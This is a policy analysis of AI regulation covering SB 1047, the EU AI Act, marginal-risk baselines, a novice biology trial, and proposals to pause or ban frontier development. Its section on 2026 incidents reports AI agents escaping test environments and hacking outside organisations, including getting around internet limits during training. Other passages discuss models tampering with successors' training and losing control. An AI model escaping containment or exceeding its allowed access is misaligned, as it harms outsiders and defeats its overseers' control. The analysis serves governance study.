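In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which restricted models directly. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

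SB 1047 would have let developers release a model without approval if they judged that it posed no unreasonable risk. They would first have had to assess the model and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Independent auditors would have checked their compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

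Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also feared that a law focused on the most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

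The complaint about basic functions is weak. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the bill restricted only the release of unsafe models, not their functions, and that customers could use a released model for anything. The setting in which a model is used is also a poor guide to the harms the bill addressed. A terrorist at home who asks a chatbot about viruses is not in a high-risk setting, makes no critical decision about a customer and handles no sensitive data.

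Newsom had a better point when he said that small models can be dangerous too. Anderljung and colleagues describe a specialised drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for poisons instead of medicines. It generated more than 40,000 molecules, some of them known chemical weapons. This is a good reason for a separate rule for such systems, as they recommend, but it does not make the largest models safe. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead.

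### What a model cannot know about its user

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more thorough argument for restricting uses. They point out that a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link, can look exactly like an ordinary one. It might say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to open a page. The malicious content is on that page, which is never shown to the model. A developer could therefore prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve the defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

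They make the same point about biological weapons. Most questions a terrorist would need to ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could not help terrorists at all would have to refuse nearly every question about bioengineering.

The strength of this argument depends on how many honest users a refusal would affect. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day for sales emails, and 1,000 come from fraudsters. If it refuses them all, it turns away 999 honest users for each fraudster. Suppose instead that it receives 100 requests a day for help in making a dangerous virus spread more easily, and one comes from a would-be terrorist. Refusing them all would affect 99 honest researchers, who could apply for special access, and might prevent an epidemic. The terrorist could still get help with routine laboratory work, so the refusal would reduce the danger without removing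 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are unacceptable whatever the user's purpose, so a model should refuse to make them. They also think it reasonable that many developers block all nude images, because the model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented and honest users lose little. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions support it.

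### Why some restrictions have to start with the model

Rules on use work when the user is a bank, a school or a hospital, because it can be found and has a licence and a reputation to lose. Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argue that such rules leave out criminals, terrorists and hostile states. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

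The developer can also do things that its customers cannot. Ritchie and colleagues note that it can change the training data or teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. If 10,000 companies build products on one model, one repair by the developer may protect them all, whereas a rule on use would require each company to find and fix the same fault. But a fault the developer misses reaches all 10,000 products, which Ritchie and colleagues compare to the danger from a failing bank on which many others depend.

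Many opponents of rules for AI models say that governments should regulate uses, not technology. Ritchie and colleagues reply that governments do both in older industries. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough, a doctor has to prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it on. Similarly, aircraft makers have to meet design standards, airlines have to maintain the aircraft, and pilots have to fly them competently.

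This shows that the two kinds of rule can coexist, but not that AI needs both. Rules for models also have drawbacks. Ritchie and colleagues report the criticism that they could concentrate power in a few companies. Anderljung and colleagues concede that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development, and that nearly every attempt to prevent bad uses also hinders good ones. A government should therefore regulate the model only where the developer can apply a specific safeguard better than anyone else. Protecting the weights from theft qualifies, as does blocking a few dangerous abilities. Preventing unfair hiring mostly does not, because fairness depends on the job, the applicants and what the employer does with the results.

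### How the EU combines the two

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses of AI and models. The European Commission originally designed it around uses. Ritchie and colleagues describe how lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | For example, social scoring | Nobody may sell or use such a system | February 2025; new prohibitions from 2 December 2026 |
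| High-risk uses | For example, hiring, lending and marking exams | Risk controls, human oversight and an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | AI that affects the safety of products with existing EU rules | Similar controls, together with the product's own rules | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Nearly all such models, with some exemptions for open ones | Technical documentation, including information for companies that build on the model | August 2025 |
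| Models with systemic risk | The most capable models, at first those above a compute threshold | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | August 2025 |

The rules for high-risk uses most resemble drug approval, because the maker has to state an intended purpose and have the system assessed for it before sale, though in most cases the maker does the assessment itself. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them nine days beforehand, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

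A company that turns a general-purpose model into hiring software gives it a purpose and becomes responsible for assessing it. The company cannot assess it well without information from the model's developer, so the Act requires developers to provide documentation. The systemic-risk rules cover dangers that do not depend on a purpose, such as help with biological weapons, but they do not require the developer to wait for approval.

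Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026) gives the wording in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* and notes that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the prohibitions extend beyond systems designed for "nudification", which means making clothed people appear naked. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must include adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, an image model cannot determine whether the person in a photograph has agreed. The simplest safeguard is to refuse to make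 intimate images of any real person, and few honest users would miss them. The ban on one use is thus, in effect, also a condition on general-purpose products.

Enforcement is harder against people who set out to break the law. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico and a German think tank. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator. One day is too short to judge a law, but the websites show why a ban also needs help from companies that authorities can reach. The same day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*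 (2026).

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Information about pathogens was on the internet before chatbots existed, so a model does not create all the danger posed by someone who uses it. If an attack has probability *p*₁ with the model and *p*₀ without it, the model's marginal risk is *p*₁ − *p*₀, but "without it" is difficult to define.

Suppose an amateur trying to make a pathogen has a 10 in a million chance of success with only books and the internet, 20 in a million with AI models already on sale, and 22 in a million with a new model. If officials allowed an increase of up to 5 in a million, they would block the new model if they compared it with books and the internet, an increase of 12, but approve it if they compared it with the models already on sale, an increase of 2.

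The small increases that Raman and colleagues warn about add up quickly. If each of ten successive models raises the chance of success by 10% over its predecessor, the last one makes success about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. A regulator who always used the latest model as the baseline and allowed increases of up to 10% would approve all ten.

The better baseline depends on whom the restriction would bind. An order against one company leaves its rivals' models on sale, so it can remove only the extra 2 in a million. Anthropic made essentially this complaint about the suspension of Fable 5. A rule that binds every developer from the start could prevent most of the 12. The objection that somebody else will supply the same ability is therefore strong against an order to one firm but weaker against a general rule. Even against a general rule, it remains strong for weights that anyone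 can already download and for models from countries the rule does not reach.

SB 1047 had a similar baseline. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. A developer could therefore have excused its model by pointing to a textbook or a small, cheap model, but not to a rival's frontier model. This would have limited the gradual increase. However, the exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have excused a model that carried out an attack by itself.

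A baseline also goes out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in March 2024, had taken part in a study that found the marginal risk of open models was low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for making intimate images without consent. Two years later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at exploiting such flaws. The earlier finding may have been right about the models of its time, but it is little evidence of how risky it would be to publish the weights of a model like Mythos.

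### A trial of novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure marginal risk directly with a randomized trial, the method used to test drugs. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to spend eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

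The participants tried five tasks that represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

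Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

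These results count against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn almost anyone into a virologist. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had expected AI to raise completion from 12% to 27%. High scores on written biology tests evidently did not translate into the same skill in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

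But the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

A drug company has an incentive to run a large enough trial, because it cannot sell a drug without showing that it works. An AI developer testing whether its model is dangerous has the opposite incentive, because a trial that is too small may miss the danger and leave the developer free to release the model. Officials should therefore judge the result by the top of its plausible range, as Raman and colleagues recommend. If the limit were a doubling of the chance of completing the core sequence, the models of mid-2025 would not pass on this evidence,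 since the data are compatible with an increase of up to 2.6 times.

The trial is also weaker evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. Its participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Some of their difficulties came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Poor manual technique and contaminated samples are harder for a chatbot to fix, so some of the gap between written tests and laboratory work may remain. Nobody can tell from the trial's results how large that gap is now, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as an estimate of the worst case.

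The trial also did not reproduce a real attack. The laboratory provided the equipment and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But a terrorist might have more training, more time and better software than these students.

The eight weeks of laboratory work would fit within Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. But Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session, when newer models were already on sale. To get such evidence in time for a decision, officials would need to have the laboratory, volunteers and analysis plan ready before the developer finished the model.

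## Frontier models: restricting development before release

Most product rules begin when a company wants to sell something, because few products can hurt the public before then; an untested drug in a laboratory freezer, for example, harms nobody. A frontier model can do harm earlier, because its developer connects it to real computers and gives it work long before customers see it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went on something other than serving paying customers. A rule that starts at release does not cover that part of the business.

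### Harm from inside the company

A model that writes software for its developer could put a flaw into code that other people rely on, or tamper with the training of the next model. An employee could also use the first model to commit a crime.

A model can also escape from a test. Testers have to let a model hack something to find out whether it is good at hacking, and if the test is poorly isolated, the model may hack a real system.

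A third danger is theft. A model's weights are computer files, and Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. A thief can therefore run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards.

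Finally, a model may be dangerous because of what it helps to build. A model that excels at AI research but knows no biology could hardly start an epidemic, but it might help its developer train a successor that could. This could happen before officials knew that the first model existed. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a harmful one.

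A ban on training would prevent all of these harms, but most have narrower remedies, such as limited access to company systems, properly isolated tests and better security. Dangerous successors are harder to prevent, because the developer wants to use a model for the same skill that makes it risky.

Anderljung and colleagues base their case for regulating frontier models on three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them. Deploying a model safely is hard because users find ways around its safeguards. Capabilities also proliferate as other people steal, copy or publish what the first developer made. Unexpected capabilities and theft can cause harm before release, so they are good reasons to test a model during training and guard its weights from the start. The difficulty of safe deployment mainly supports rules on release.

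### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had accessed four other services. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet from test environments run by other companies and had got into the systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company.

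Several pauses followed. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got around limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

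These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. They happened at three companies, so one careless team cannot explain them all. They also show that a developer can stop training for a few weeks without collapsing, which is evidence against a company's claim that any delay would be ruinous.

These incidents do not show that a catastrophe is near. No deaths have been reported, and the reported damage was limited. In Anthropic's and Meta's cases, the tests were set up wrongly, so the models did not have to defeat a well-built barrier. OpenAI's July breach is more worrying because its agents broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. But nobody can calculate an escape rate from these incidents without knowing how many similar tests ended safely.

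Most of the harm also came from testing rather than training, which supports strict rules for test environments more than a limit on model size. The September incident weakens the distinction between testing and training, because developers now train agents partly by letting them practise with real tools. A containment rule should therefore also cover training runs in which a model can act on other computers.

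### Notice and a safety case

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual route to approval before training. A developer would first notify the government of any planned training run above a compute threshold. Later it would also have to submit a safety case, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its testing plans. Eventually a regulator could refuse permission, as regulators already can for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

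This plan relies mainly on the precautionary principle, because it requires the developer to show that the training run is safe enough. The developer has no model to test yet, so it has to forecast the model's abilities from smaller ones, and that forecast can't include unexpected capabilities. Officials can judge the security plan much better, because locks, access rules and isolated computers exist before training starts. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees.

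A sensible permit would therefore be conditional. Officials could approve the security arrangements at the start, then require tests at set points during training and stop the run if a dangerous ability appeared. Belfield also suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance. This would be easier to enforce than a fine, because a developer cannot train the model without the chips.

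### Stopping work under way

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* notes that companies that fail to comply could face civil or criminal penalties. The justification for this power is preventing harm to outsiders. It would place little burden on careful developers, since officials could use it only when they see a serious danger.

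The Commerce Department may learn of an attack too late to stop it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the developer needed a week to find out, the department would have needed at least as long, so an order could have prevented a repeat but not the attack itself.

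*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause earlier, when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. The mildest version relies on public pressure. In others, developers agree to pause, or a shared auditor tests their models and all the developers pause if one model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A shared pause removes much of the advantage a rival would gain when another developer's model fails. But it also halts every developer's work because of one company's failure, so the others would want good evidence that the danger applied to their models too.

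### Slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They believe the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and they want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they have not yet asked anyone to slow down, so their request is only preparation for a restriction.

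In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because models had begun to help build their successors and a more capable system that behaved like OpenAI's agents could do far more damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three-step plan. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make the models safer.

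The argument for waiting is that people can use the time to learn about a risk and reduce it, and it fails if they do neither. Gan distinguishes danger that accumulates every month a model is in use from danger that comes with each increase in capability. Slower progress adds to the first kind and does not by itself change the second.

Suppose a model carries a 1% risk each month and the step to the next model carries a 5% risk. Taking that step after three months gives a total risk of about 8%. Waiting six months raises the total to about 11% if nothing else changes, but lowers it to about 7% if safety research halves both risks after the first three months.

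Gan also considers moving computing power from customers to safety research without slowing progress. In Gan's main scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress. Slowing capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. However, based on the accounts that show 73% of spending going elsewhere, customers would lose less if the computing power came from capability research instead.

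The percentages come from judgments about risk, and nobody has measured how much an extra chip improves safety. A developer could also label ordinary research as safety research, since the two overlap. The result is still a useful challenge to the case for a slowdown, because requiring more safety work might achieve much of the same benefit.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project says it would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, such as less than 1% existential risk per company per month. A company at that limit all year would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The group accepts that such a rule would be hard to implement well.

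### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need approval before deployment. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for some violations, and companies could be dissolved.

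Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. The first version, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The later version, as given in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity. The change matters because some existing models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks.

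Both definitions describe what a finished system can do, so a developer may not know that a system violates the ban until after building it. The temporary pause would therefore be the main restriction at first. It has no fixed end, so it could last indefinitely if Congress created the department but refused to fund it.

The bill relies on the argument that the worst outcome should be avoided even if its probability is unknown. Some people in the industry agree, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team who said in support of the bill that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". But to justify a permanent ban, the sponsors have to believe more than that superintelligence would be dangerous today. They also have to believe that nobody could ever make it safe, or that a later Congress would lift the ban if somebody did.

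Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. Democrats did win in November, but President Trump can still veto the bill. He told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

### A treaty with limits on training and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the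 agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as 60-fold a year, which would shorten this to about 14 months.

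Advocates of restricting development want to stop before training because controlling a model's use is much harder. Before a dangerous model exists, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres, but afterwards a small group of chips anywhere could run it. Barnett points out that even a developer that deleted the model might be unable to prove to a rival country that no copies remained.

Scher and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that their treaty, which could last for decades, would mean giving up useful AI. Somebody who put the risk at 0.1% would have little reason to accept the treaty. At 10%, they might accept it, but they would still have to ask whether a five-year halt or a higher limit could remove most of the danger.

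| Proposal | Trigger | What follows | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's gradual plan | A planned training run above a compute threshold | Notice, then a safety case, and eventually approval | Precaution, with the burden of proof on the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Officials may suspend development | Harm to outsiders above a risk threshold |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None yet | Work on tools for a later slowdown | Keeping the option open |
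| Amodei's September essay | Capabilities that improve faster than safety work can keep up | A slower pace, with evaluators inside the companies | Time to learn about risks and reduce them |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence for the ban; advanced development for the pause | A permanent ban, and a pause until rules exist | Avoiding the worst outcome |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, or restricted research | A prohibition that could last for decades | Extinction risk and steps nobody can undo |

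### When two states would both stop

Critics of these proposals often say that no country will stop while its rival continues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, tests this claim with a model of two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Pausing removes this risk but slows the state down.

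A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both states score −*C*, where *C* is the cost of the catastrophe compared with the value of winning. Take two equally capable states. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, and with the paper's values, a state that races alone has an 82% chance. Its average score is then:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

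If both race, each scores 0.425 − 0.15*C* on average. The table gives one state's score for three values of *C*.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better than pausing whether the rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). So both states race, although each would do better if both paused, which is the prisoner's dilemma that critics have in mind.

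When *C* is 4, a state does best by copying its rival. If the rival pauses, for example, racing would lower the state's score from 0.50 to 0.20. A mutual pause is therefore stable, but each state's fear that the other will race can prevent it. When *C* is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, because racing makes a disaster more likely and a disaster would be much worse than losing.

For equal states, a mutual pause becomes stable when *C* reaches about 1.6, and pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does when *C* reaches about 8.9. Between those values, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. That probability must be at least 79% if *C* is 2, and at least 31% if *C* is 4. Imperfect inspections can therefore make a pause possible, and states need less trust in each other if they think a catastrophe would be worse.

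Agreeing to pause is harder when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should pause once *C* exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races. The weaker state would keep racing until *C* exceeded about 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. To get the weaker state to pause below that level, an agreement would have to offer it an incentive, such as a share of the benefits, or threaten it with a penalty.

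A smaller gap between winning and losing makes restraint easier. If the loser still got 0.3 instead of nothing, a mutual pause between equal states would be stable at a *C* of about 0.8 or higher. This gives leading countries a reason to promise to share the benefits of powerful AI, though a rival might not believe them.

### What the race model leaves out

The result depends heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of researchers. If leaders believe the risk is 1% but expect the same gain in speed from racing, a mutual pause is stable only when *C* is at least 38. Human extinction may well be that bad, but a model that assumes superintelligence is dangerous will not persuade a leader who doubts it.

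In the model, a pause is also slow, perfectly safe development, after which one of the states still wins. Under a permanent ban neither state would win, so the temptation to break it would be greater. And the states in the model choose only once, whereas real governments could stop, watch each other and start again. That could make cooperation easier, since each could respond to cheating, unless the cheater had already won.

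Roussel and colleagues think that governments have come to see losing control of AI as more harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Trump's speech to the United Nations suggests that expert concern does not always reach decision-makers. National leaders also face elections and lobbying, so they may not do what is best for their country even if they know what it is.

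### Displacement to rivals

A restriction has less effect if the work it stops continues elsewhere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk beginning one alone. A national law would solve this problem among American companies, but it would not stop developers in other countries from continuing.

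Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries stopped together and nobody else did, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, though the gap depends on which ability is measured. Once they catch up to a model, holding it back prevents little misuse.

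These gaps roughly limit how long one country can slow development on its own. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than both the four-month and six-month gaps, but the extra year or two he hopes for is longer than either. He wants tighter controls on advanced chips going to China and better protection against the theft and copying of American models, which might widen the lead. Without a wider lead, a slowdown of a year or two would need China's cooperation.

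A short pause can be useful even if development shifts to competitors. Four months may be enough to repair important software or finish a biology trial. A pause also prevents accidents inside the companies that observe it, whatever their competitors do. Competitors may slow down too if they depend on copying the leader's models or methods. But a competitor with less concern for safety could also take the lead, and the restriction would then move the danger instead of reducing it.

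Some restrictions shift hardly any development to competitors. Requiring an American company to isolate its tests and guard its weights gives a Chinese competitor at most a little time, and it makes the weights harder for anyone to steal. A halt to all training gives competitors much more time.

### Checking that others have stopped

In a June 2026 post, two senior figures at Anthropic supported the option of a coordinated slowdown if companies could confirm that their rivals had slowed down. They were concerned that a bad actor might use the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

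Large training runs are relatively easy to find. They need thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and Belfield notes that many of the steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Inspectors could record where new chips go, look for unexplained power use and visit data centres. Under the draft treaty, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

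Existing chips are harder to track, because nobody has a complete list of them. A government might also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, whether or not it was hiding anything there. Developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller groups of chips, which would cost more and intrude further on privacy.

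Inspectors are much more likely to catch a huge secret training run than a secret improvement in methods, because research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This would be intrusive for scientists, and it would work less well once AI systems could do much of the research themselves.

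The race model suggests how good verification has to be. With a *C* of 4, a pause would require only modest confidence in the rival, so checks on large data centres might be enough even if some research continued. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence for decades needs stronger checks, because small violations would accumulate.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

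The new condition makes commercial sense, since a company that stops in a close race may lose its place to a less careful competitor. But companies are also most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, and under this condition Anthropic would not have to pause then. If every leading developer adopted it, none would have to stop unless it was far ahead of the others.

OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some training in August, so Sanders' office was too harsh when it said in September that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promises to pause. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But these companies chose when to stop and resume. Their pauses show that restraint is possible for weeks, while the abandoned pledge suggests that the public should not rely on it for longer without a rule that also binds competitors.

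### Whether the lead is worth protecting

The case against restraint is strongest when a rival would use powerful AI to dominate other countries. After the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AEI argued that a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. American restrictions could put Americans at greater risk if authoritarian governments built superintelligence first.

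Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this argument needs three premises, and rejects all of them: that the leader can keep its lead, that safety rules would slow it down significantly, and that the security gained by being first exceeds the danger from hasty development.

The best evidence concerns the first premise. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. People change jobs, companies publish models, and later developers can achieve the same results with fewer chips.

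The figures are less decisive than they look. The ranking measures which answers people prefer in ordinary conversations, so it may miss a large difference in hacking or scientific research. On another test that Abiri cites, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3, but by then the best models were scoring close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. If a future leader's models greatly sped up its own research, it might also keep its advantage, and a six-month lead could matter more than it did in 2025.

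Rapid copying also weakens one argument for withholding models. If a rival can match any new model within months, an American company that withholds one prevents little lasting harm, although releasing it would also bring the company little lasting power. Abiri's evidence therefore supports agreements that include the rival, along with safety measures that do not depend on keeping an ability secret, such as better defences.

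On the second premise, Abiri points out that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. This is plausible for security rules and tests that take a few weeks, but it does not apply to a treaty meant to stop progress. The third premise is the hardest to settle because it depends on how likely a loss of control is. Someone who thinks it is likely sees no benefit in developing advanced AI first, while someone who thinks it is very unlikely may reasonably fear a hostile state more.

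China has also loosened rules partly to compete. Abiri notes that in 2023 China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and content controls. Each country can therefore use the other's looser rules to justify loosening its own.

### An option that may expire

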